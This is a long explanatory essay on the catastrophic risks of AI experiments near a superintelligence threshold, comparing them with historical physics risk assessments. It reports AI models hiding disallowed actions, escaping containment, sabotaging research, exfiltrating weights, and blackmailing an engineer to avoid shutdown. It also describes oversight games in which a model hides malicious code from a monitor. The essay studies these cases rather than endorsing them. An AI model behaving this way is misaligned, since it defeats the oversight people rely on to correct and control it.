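# Experimenting with AI near superintelligence: the risks and the case for caution

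## What the threshold is and why an experiment could cross it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. No developer has announced such a system, but several companies say they are trying to build one. Some researchers think the attempt could cause a catastrophe before any product reaches the public. They worry about experiments, meaning any training run, test or internal use of an AI system whose abilities nobody yet knows.

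METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that examining a finished model shortly before release will not catch a system that misbehaves during training or while the company's own staff are using it. Researchers who handle dangerous pathogens and developers of nuclear technology have to take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results. METR wants the same rule for AI that could automate AI research or help build advanced biological weapons. The comparison fits only in part, because a laboratory usually knows which pathogen it is handling, while an AI developer does not know in advance how dangerous its next model will be.

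The case for caution therefore rests on a threshold, the level of ability beyond which an AI system could cause a catastrophe that people could not stop or reverse. Nobody knows exactly where it lies. It may well be below superintelligence, since a system could be mediocre at much intellectual work and still be very good at breaking into computers or designing other AI systems. The threshold presumably also depends on conditions outside the system, such as how well people have secured their computers.

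Whether a system past the threshold would do harm depends a good deal on alignment, which means making an AI system behave as intended and accept human correction. Alignment is unsolved for systems far more capable than people. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". If alignment failed in a capable enough system, the result could be loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop AI systems.

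The fallback is containment, which means technical limits on what a system under study can reach or affect, such as keeping it on a test computer with no internet connection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists both assessing loss-of-control risk and secure infrastructure for testing among its research topics, so containment still needs work too.

### How developers make a frontier model

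A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, released or not. Like nearly all current AI, it is a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called "weights". Training adjusts these weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes this work as a series of stages that often overlap.

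Pretraining uses most of the data and a great deal of the computing power. For weeks or months, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run the model through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. The training software compares the model's predictions with the data and corrects the weights whenever a prediction is wrong. The result is a base model with broad knowledge. During pretraining, the model ordinarily has no means of acting beyond producing predictions.

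Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. The model tries a task, often many times. Each attempt gets a score, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The score may come from human preferences. In mathematics and programming, it can be automatic, because a computer can check the answer or run the code. Alignment is hard partly because the score is only a proxy for what the developer wanted, so a model that finds a loophole in the scoring earns the same reward as one that does the task as intended.

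A model can also start to act on computers during RL. To practise programming properly, it has to write programs, run them, see what went wrong and try again, so developers give it a machine to work on, normally inside some form of containment. A model that acts through tools in this way, over many steps, is called an agent.

Testing begins before training ends. Anthropic takes snapshots of a model at various points in training and tests several of them, according to the system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. Some tests use a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. This makes sense, because a model's refusal of a dangerous request shows little about whether it could have carried it out. But it means testers sometimes work with the least restrained version of a system, and they learn little about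 an agent's hacking skill unless it has tools and something to attack.

Next comes internal use, also called internal deployment, when the developer's staff use the model for work inside the company. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement. Signs of unusual ability during training had worried the company, so before giving staff access it held a 24-hour alignment review, which it had never done before, to get some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own infrastructure. The last stage is release to customers, which some models never reach. Before release, an agent may already have spent weeks running programs on its developer's machines.

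### Why a developer learns what a model can do only afterwards

Unlike conventional software, a frontier model does not run on instructions that a programmer wrote and can read. As Bengio and colleagues explain, the model discovers patterns in data for itself and stores what it learns in its weights, where engineers cannot simply look it up. Developers can forecast fairly well how much better a larger model will be at predicting text, but not which new things it will be able to do, so they have to train it and then test it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, concludes that a developer could unknowingly build a system that is better than its top engineers at improving AI.

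Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, for example, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The model's security skill came from general training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. When Anthropic tested the model, it found "a striking leap in cyber capabilities". Without human help, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic decided to give it only to a few partners, for defensive work. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) used a score that combines many tests of ability, and estimated the general improvement at more than eight months of normal progress in about two months.

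*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, found a real advance, though in a field that was already moving fast. The model did somewhat better than its predecessors on self-contained hacking puzzles and much better on simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports sceptics' fair point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security tests and was launched without causing a catastrophe.

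So the surprise was that some months of progress arrived early, and Anthropic had seen signs of it during training. It was nothing like a jump from harmless to unstoppable. That is reassuring to anyone who thinks the threshold is many years away, but if it is only months away, a surprise of this size would be enough to cross it.

Testing a model after training does not settle the question either. Mythos Preview did so well on many of Anthropic's most objective tests that they were no longer informative, so the company had to rely on noisy trends and its staff's impressions. Late in the process, it also discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Models have also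 become more likely to tell a test from real use, as Bengio and colleagues note, so a dangerous ability could stay hidden until after release. Even after training, a model can do more if its users let it compute for longer or add software that helps it plan and use tools.

Developers have tried to make this checkable by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and these may or may not be safely below the real one. It can also be hard to tell whether a model has reached them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data and agreed with Anthropic that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But the review also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's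 early warning threshold for automated research.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The fear that AI could move quickly from useful to uncontrollable owes much to Irving John Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought people would then never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He believed that human survival depended on building such a machine early (quoted on organism.earth, an online library).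 But he had already acknowledged in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) that the explosion might lead either to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. Researchers now use the term recursive self-improvement for this loop, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Good's reasoning doesn't establish how fast the loop would run, because each better machine might also be harder to design. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, as reported by Hastings-Woodhouse, considers a runaway loop possible but a gradual build-up more likely, which could give people time to intervene.

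### Three ways an experiment could end badly

The system under study might act harmfully. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* mentions attempts to sabotage later AI research, to copy a model's weights out of the company's computers, and to win human supporters by persuasion or coercion. Milder versions of such behaviour have already occurred. In rare cases, Anthropic has seen its models take clearly disallowed actions, and in even rarer cases the models seemed to hide those actions deliberately. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got past their containment and attacked another company's systems. People could still stop and correct these models, but they might not be able to if a system past the threshold behaved similarly.

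A different danger is that AI speeds up research until people lose oversight of it, even if no single model misbehaves. A company sets a capable model to work on its successor, the successor does the same job faster, and engineers who used to understand every change end up approving work they cannot check. If a flaw enters, several generations of models may inherit it before anyone notices. Anthropic's safety policy treats automated research as a separate risk, with a capability threshold at the point where AI compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview fell short of this threshold, but held that conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

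Even if the experiment goes as planned, someone might steal the model. A trained model is a set of files, so copying its weights costs very little, even though developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief with enough computing power could run the model without monitoring, and the developer could not recall it. The theft of an experimental model may be worse than the theft of a released one, because the laboratory may hold versions with no safeguards.

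Distillation is a looser kind of copying that doesn't require the model's weights. A developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained students on outputs from its own large reasoning model, reportedly spending about $10,000 to fine-tune one of them. An outsider would need access to the teacher's outputs, so distillation is less of a threat to a model that only its developer uses.

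These dangers call for different precautions. Even a perfectly aligned model could be stolen, and a laboratory with perfect security could still hand its research over to machines faster than its staff could follow. The dangers can also overlap, as when a model copies its own weights to an outside computer.

### How capable models are in December 2026

Experts disagree about whether today's models are near the threshold. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the company's best public model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. In the autumn, an OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. Companies also have unreleased models that outsiders know little about. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams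 Building AI* (2026) reports that METR reviewed internal data on some of Anthropic's unreleased models, but that the company redacted much of the most informative evidence. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) cites experts who think superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027. According to Smith's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the computer scientist Ramez Naam disagrees, arguing that AI still automates only short pieces of the research process and that each further gain in ability should speed up the work by less.

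## The first atomic bomb test and the particle colliders

Like AI researchers today, physicists have asked whether an experiment could destroy the world. They asked before the first atomic bomb test in 1945 and again in 1999, before starting up a new particle collider. Both times they tried to work out the danger on paper, decided to go ahead, and turned out to be right.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

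At a 1942 meeting in Berkeley, California, the physicist Edward Teller raised the fear that an atomic bomb might set the air alight. The bomb would release energy by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, but Teller was worried about fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Air is mostly nitrogen. If a bomb made some of it hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, the energy released might heat the next layer of air enough for fusion, and so on around the planet.

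Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, recount that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to discuss with Arthur Compton, another leader of the project, whether an atomic explosion could ignite the air. Oppenheimer and Compton concluded that they needed experiments to rule this out, but nobody did those experiments before the test, code-named Trinity, in July 1945. Hans Bethe, the head of theory at Los Alamos, estimated that the explosion would not produce enough heat or pressure to ignite the air, but the physicists could not call it impossible because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

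A year later, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave a fuller analysis in a secret report, LA-602. They compared the energy that burning air would produce with the energy it would lose. In air heated by a bomb, some nitrogen nuclei collide and fuse, and each reaction releases up to 17.7 million electronvolts (the electronvolt is a unit of energy for single particles). The products share this energy with the nuclei around them, which keeps the air hot. But electrons take up part of the energy and give it off as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the X-rays carry it away.

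The three physicists calculated both rates over a range of temperatures and called the ratio of loss to production the "safety factor". When they did not know a value, they assumed a dangerous one. In one version of the calculation, they let nitrogen nuclei react as often as their size would allow. Losses still exceeded production at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, but heating the air to worrying temperatures would have taken bombs far larger than any then planned. Even at those temperatures, another cooling effect would have helped to stop the reaction.

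The report ends less confidently. Teller and his co-authors still saw a remote possibility of some more complicated form of burning, and they called for further work because of "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström quotes this passage as a warning about AI and writes as if the project had gone ahead with Trinity in spite of it. But the report dates from a year after the test, though the necessary measurements were also missing in 1945. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to make them, without telling the physicists who used it what the data were for. Wiescher and Langanke explain that nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than Teller and his co-authors had assumed, so their error was on the safe side.

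In an interview that the writer Pearl Buck published in 1959, Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The physicist Adrian Kent examined this claim in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) and could not see how any meaningful calculation would have given that result. Bethe told him, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Compton's figure was probably a guess, although the physics behind the decision was good.

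### The collider review

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory, smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, traces the alarm about RHIC to a published letter by the physicist Frank Wilczek. Wilczek dismissed the idea that RHIC could make a black hole, but he mentioned another disaster scenario, which he called "not plausible", and the press took it up. Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report. They finished it by the end of September 1999 and saw no reason to delay the collider.

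The revised version of the review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, considers three disasters. One was a black hole, which they ruled out because gravity in a RHIC collision would be weaker than the nuclear force by a factor of at least 10²². Another was a collapse of empty space. Some physicists have speculated that the vacuum is not in its most stable state, and that a violent enough collision could tip it into a different one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

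The reviewers spent most of their effort on strangelets, which are hypothetical lumps of "strange matter" containing a kind of particle that ordinary nuclei lack. A dangerous strangelet would pull in ordinary nuclei and convert them into strange matter until it had consumed the Earth. This could happen only if four conditions all held: strange matter is stable in bulk, very small lumps of it last long enough to do harm, RHIC can make one, and the lump has a negative charge, since a positive one would repel nuclei. Jaffe and colleagues gave separate reasons for thinking each condition unlikely.

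The reviewers also appealed to cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been colliding with matter and with each other for billions of years, often at energies as high as RHIC's. An earlier calculation had found about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us by now. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years. If none of the natural collisions destroyed the vacuum, the chance that one of RHIC's would is at most about 2 × 10⁻³⁶. For strangelets, the reviewers pointed to the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it. The Moon has survived about 10²⁸ collisions between incoming iron nuclei and iron nuclei on its surface, at energies that older accelerators had reached.

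The Moon's survival is weaker evidence that colliders are safe than it looks. A strangelet made there by a cosmic ray would move at high speed and might break up before doing any harm, whereas one made in a collider, where two beams meet head-on, could be almost at rest. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found several such loopholes, though he said they did not affect the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that sufficiently unlikely assumptions would defeat the lunar argument, and said they relied mainly on theory.

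### How small is small enough

In his later paper, Kent objected that nobody had decided how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment can go ahead, though he did not claim that RHIC was dangerous. In the revised review, the Moon's survival gave an upper limit on the risk over RHIC's ten-year run of between 2 × 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁵, depending on the assumptions. Another group of physicists used the rate at which stars explode and got a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸. Kent multiplied these limits by the world's population, then about six billion, to get the maximum expected number of deaths. This was 120 for the other group's limit and 60,000 for the weakest limit from the Moon.

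These are upper bounds, as Kent stressed, and the real risk may well be zero. But several physicists had said that the bounds alone were reassuring. The first version of the review described "a comfortable margin of error" for cases that included a bound of about one in 10,000. After Kent's criticism, a revised version dropped the phrase and stated that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent found the revision scientifically adequate but was troubled by the policy implications. He believed the US government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

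Kent based his standard on the rules that already protect the public from radiation. He calculated that, to be consistent with them, an experiment should carry a risk of global catastrophe no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even if one places no value on future generations. With six billion people, that comes to six expected deaths in a million years. The bound from exploding stars, spread over ten years, is two million times higher than this limit. Kent wanted scientists to agree on a limit before anyone proposed a risky experiment, and people with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate.

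His limit is so strict that it is hard to see how anybody could show that an experiment meets it. Anyone who argues for a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ makes mistakes much more often than that.

### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this problem into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. The probability of catastrophe is then

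P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". A safety report supplies only P(X|A), the risk given that its own reasoning is correct. Suppose a report puts this at one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the risk of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total is

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

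or just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw, so a more impressive number in the report would hardly help. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of a risk below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful machine near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. Put 10⁻⁴⁰ into the formula in place of one in a billion, and the total is still one in a million.

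One in a thousand is a reasonable guess for the chance that an argument has a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got the scrutiny that those in leading journals get, although physics may be less prone to error. The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and they admit that nobody has much idea what it is. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so it would be misleading to treat every flaw as a step towards disaster.

 

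RHIC is an example of experts making mistakes in the safety case for a machine that was safe anyway. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap in the cosmic-ray argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would observe the Earth's survival even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still got a risk below 10⁻¹² a year. Advances in string theory also later undermined Wilczek's reason for dismissing black holes, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016).

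Ord and colleagues argue that the formula still allows acts such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so won't end the world. No plausible mechanism connects the two, they reason, so not dropping the pencil is just as likely to be fatal and the risks cancel out. They also accept that some doubt always remains, but independent arguments can reduce it. Physicists defended the Large Hadron Collider in this way. They argued that any tiny black hole would evaporate, and that one that didn't would be unable to shed its electric charge, which it would have to do to be dangerous. If both claims were wrong, they added, black holes from cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

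### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as six to seven megatons, and other accounts give slightly different ranges. The actual yield was 15 megatons.

The designers misjudged the fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. They counted on the lighter one, lithium-6, which made up about 40%, and neglected the contribution of the heavier lithium-7. As The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon* explains, neutrons in the explosion turned lithium-7 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses very energetically, so most of the lithium-7 became extra fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands within hours. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, count about 665 islanders who received too much radiation.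 The fallout also hit a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died.

Ord and colleagues distinguish three places where a risk calculation can fail: the underlying theory, the model that applies the theory to a particular case, and the arithmetic. At Castle Bravo the theory was sound, but the model left out an important reaction. The bomb's designers were experts in a hard science and knew that the stakes were high, but they still underestimated the yield by a factor of more than two.

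LA-602 was not necessarily as unreliable. The bomb's designers were trying to predict its yield, so an omission could make their estimate too high or too low. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted a limit, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger where they were unsure. But exaggerating the reactions they knew about would not protect against a reaction they had left out.

### Calculating the risk from AI

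Physicists could write LA-602 because they had a theory they could calculate from. They knew what would feed a fire in the air and what would cool it, and they could use a pessimistic value for anything they had not measured. AI researchers have no comparable theory. They can't calculate from a training plan what the finished model will be able to do or what it will try to do, so they don't know which quantities need pessimistic values. They also have no evidence like the Moon's survival through billions of years of natural nuclear collisions, because nobody knows of an earlier superintelligence whose effects we could look for.

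The more closely physicists studied the risks of igniting the air and creating strangelets, the less likely disaster seemed, whereas many AI researchers have thought about catastrophe for years and still consider it a serious possibility. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that they give odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. These odds are well above one in a billion, though they usually cover AI development as a whole, and the risk from a single experiment would be lower.

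The possibility of a flawed argument adds little to risks this large, but it matters when a developer claims that the risk is very small. Suppose a company produces a safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead, and estimates the risk of catastrophe from a training run at one in a million. If the argument has a one-in-ten chance of being flawed, and a flaw would mean a 1% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is about one in a thousand. These numbers are invented, but a one-in-ten chance of a flaw does not seem too high for a science this young.

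In May 2025 Tegmark, who teaches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for safe AI, called on AI companies to calculate the risk before releasing a superintelligence. He named the probability of losing control of such a system the "Compton constant" and estimated it at 90%. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he told The Guardian (*AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, 2025). He hoped that if several companies agreed on a figure, governments would find the political will for global safety rules. The name is a little unfortunate, given what Bethe thought of Compton's number. The Guardian's article gives that number as one in three million, about a ninth of the figure Kent reports.

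In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), Tegmark and three of his students had tried to show how such a calculation might begin. The paper studied whether a weaker, trusted AI model can supervise a stronger one. Models played four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. In one game, a model hides a malicious flaw in a program and another inspects the code. The researchers used the results to estimate how the success of oversight depends on the gap in general ability, measured in Elo, the rating system used in chess. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger player would normally win about ten contests out of eleven, oversight succeeded in roughly 9% to 14% of cases in three of the games. In the fourth, a debate before a judge, it succeeded in 52% of cases, compared with the 50% expected if the judge guessed at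 random.

This is a real attempt at measurement, and more realistic tests could improve it, but it is still far from giving a probability of losing control of a superintelligence. The researchers had told the models to play the villain, and they acknowledge that acting out an escape is very different from escaping. They also report that experts disagree widely about the probability. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers it negligible, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put it at 10% to 20%. Häggström says that no reliable estimates exist for the release of new models. A company that followed Tegmark's advice today would therefore be guessing, and a precise percentage might mislead people into thinking the company had measured the risk.

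*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers this objection with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities from expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. I think this reply defends caution better than it defends Tegmark's calculation.

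A rough estimate of a 10% risk is reason enough to hold back, even if the true figure is 2% or 30%. But an equally rough estimate of one in a million doesn't justify going ahead, because the true risk could be thousands of times higher.

Even a reliable estimate of the risk would not settle Kent's question of how much risk is acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström cites, would accept a 2% risk of extinction from AI because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Kent's limit for colliders was 10⁻¹⁵ a year. The total risk also depends on how often people take it. If each new system independently has a probability p of causing permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control after n systems is (1 − p)ⁿ, a version of a formula that Engels and colleagues give. At 2% per system, that chance falls below one half at the 35th system.

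## The argument that the first dangerous experiment cannot be repeated

If the first atomic bomb had set the air alight, nobody could have repeated the test with a safer design. The physicists had a theory good enough to get it right the first time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, believe AI developers are heading for a similarly unrepeatable experiment without such a theory. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that people will get only one attempt at aligning a system past the threshold, and that an attempt using anything like today's methods would end in human extinction.

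Yudkowsky had already made this argument in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, where he wrote that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". Researchers often call this the problem of the "first critical try".

### Before and After

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page on the book's website, divides the development of AI into two periods. Before, no AI is able to kill everyone or to resist correction. After, some AI or group of AIs could do so if it preferred to. The argument has four steps:

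1. Developers can safely test alignment methods only on systems too weak to cause a catastrophe.
2. The methods also have to work on the first system strong enough to cause one.
3. That system has options that no earlier system had, so good results in the earlier tests do not show that it will behave well.
4. If it behaves badly, people cannot improve the methods and try again.

Most of this argument is hard to deny for anyone who accepts that there is a threshold. Below it, researchers can study an AI that cheats on a test or threatens an engineer, change the training, and run the experiment again. Above it, a failure may by definition be irreversible. This is true even if people survive, because survivors who could not regain control would have no second attempt. The main dispute is over how well success below the threshold predicts success above it.

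Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI's good behavior in tests tells us very little if the AI could not have taken over at the time. Suppose a country is considering making a man called Bob its dictator, and tests him by making him the mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching him and can still beat him up and refuse him the real job, so the trial shows little about what he would do with an army. Likewise, an AI that knows it could not get away with a takeover has a reason to behave well, whatever it wants.

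Researchers could try to trick a weak AI into thinking it had a chance to take over, and then train it not to use that chance. Yudkowsky and Soares reply on their book's website that an AI weak enough to fall for the trick differs from the AI that matters. Being told about a weapon is also different from having built one and understanding it in detail. Researchers could instead try to read the AI's thoughts and predict how it would react to a real opportunity. This might work if they had a good theory of how the AI thinks, but nobody could test that theory in the relevant conditions beforehand. The AI might change a great deal on the way to superintelligence, or design successors that work differently inside. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar objection to having several superintelligences police one another, because this too would have to work the first time.

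Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt when they have reliable tools and a theory that predicts well, but they see nothing like this in AI. They add that even an excellent theory can fail in new conditions. In their example, aliens offer humanity great wealth for making a delivery to another star at close to the speed of light, and threaten to destroy the Earth if the delivery fails. Scientists who knew only Newton's physics would have failed despite its enormous record of successful predictions, because Newton's laws do not hold at such speeds. Their only warnings would have been small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury.

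The example shows that a theory can have plenty of evidence behind it and still contain a fatal error, but it doesn't show how common such errors are. Engineers also used Newton's physics to send astronauts to the Moon, where nobody had been before.

### A threshold without a warning sign

Another page of the website, *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, argues that developers cannot rely on continuing until they see signs of danger and then stopping, because the threshold may look unremarkable. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to someone sprinting towards a cliff in darkness and fog. Chimpanzee brains, for example, resemble human brains but are about a quarter of the size. No extra component explains why humans went to the Moon and chimpanzees did not, and an observer looking only at the brains could hardly have said where between the two the important line lay. AI might cross a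 comparable line when it becomes able to automate all of AI research, which could happen quietly inside a laboratory, without any earlier accident to alert the public.

The comparison with brains overlooks that humans had brains of roughly the modern size for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone left the planet. An observer who watched their behaviour would have seen fire, language and farming long before rockets. AI developers also watch behaviour, by testing what their models can do, but this would give them warning only if the signs came early enough and the tests detected them. Anthropic's trouble in measuring Claude Mythos Preview gives some reason to doubt that both conditions would hold.

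Not knowing where the danger begins also makes it hard to say when to stop. The same reasoning would have applied to the models of 2020, and stopping then would have meant giving up several years of useful and mostly harmless progress. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people would have to act before they were certain, and argue that by the time they were certain it would be too late.

### Gradual progress as a rehearsal

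Paul Christiano, who expects AI to improve gradually, made the main objection in his 2022 essay "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". A comment under *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* cites his complaint that Yudkowsky kept switching between the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try and the claim that they can learn nothing useful from experiments and failures before it. Christiano agreed that the critical try comes only once, but he thought researchers would "learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error".

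If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, researchers can use each one to prepare for the next. They will presumably catch a model that is bad at deception before one that is good at it exists. They can then look for the cause, change the training and see whether the change still works on the following model. By the time a model could do irreversible harm, they would have repeated this process many times, and the increase in capability from the previous model would be no bigger than earlier ones.

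The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar argument in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. He points out that people might catch AIs attempting a takeover and learn from that. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, usually by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. Carlsmith thinks much of the worry about first critical tries depends on whether such practice is possible with AI. His later plan, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith 2025), starts by making an AI follow instructions in situations where it could not successfully go rogue, and aims for good behaviour in situations where it could.

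The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a "normal technology", also expect rehearsals in the economy. They argue that an AI system would have to prove reliable in less important work before anyone gave it control over something important, and that a system with a dangerous habit of taking instructions too literally would fail at that stage. This argument is reasonable for products that customers can reject. But such trials offer less protection against a dangerous experiment, which may happen before any customer sees the system. A dangerous system might also pass them if it understood that it was being tested.

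Reviewers have also found gaps in the book's argument. A reviewer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, judged the central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in a takeover, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Gradual progress is relevant to all three, because a long series of increasingly capable models would give researchers more to learn from and might give them better tools for defence.

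*Irretrievability* answers with the example of the Mars Observer, an $813 million space probe. Controllers lost contact with it after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The investigators' best guess was that a valve had leaked during the flight, so that fuel and oxidiser vapours collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA's engineers had years of experience with other probes and could test the parts on Earth, but this fault developed over eleven months in space. NASA was able to learn from the loss, and its next Mars orbiter arrived safely in 1997, but after a loss of control over AI there might be nobody able to make a second attempt.

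Some defenders of the book accept that there will be warnings. In a comment on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, one imagines an AI that tries to take over with only a 10% chance of success because it expects stronger AIs to replace it. People would probably survive this attempt and learn from it, but an AI with a 95% chance of success would still be in a new situation.

This is a good reply to the idea that gradual progress is enough. An AI's abilities can grow smoothly while its reasons for behaving well change abruptly. A misaligned AI that expects to fail has the same reason to cooperate as Bob has in front of the townspeople, and it may lose that reason over a single generation of models. Rehearsals would then reveal mainly the AIs that are careless or impatient. How reassuring rehearsals are depends partly on how patient a misaligned AI would be and how well it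 could hide. Current models are often neither patient nor good at hiding, which helps researchers. The value of rehearsals also depends on how much time people have to learn between models, and they would have much less if AI began to speed up its own development.

Alignment researchers give a range of answers. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger wrote that he thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but that he remained very worried about future ones. In *Returning to ARC*, an alignment researcher guesses a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. That is more hopeful than Yudkowsky's view, but 20–30% is still a large risk to take with an experiment nobody can repeat.

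### Whether good behaviour carries over

Nobody can safely test whether good behaviour survives the move from Before to After, but researchers can test whether alignment training still works after smaller moves from one kind of situation to another.

Some older Claude models behaved badly in invented dilemmas. In one, the model learns that a company is about to shut it down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair, which it can use for blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) retrained Claude Sonnet 4 in various ways and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime when given the chance.

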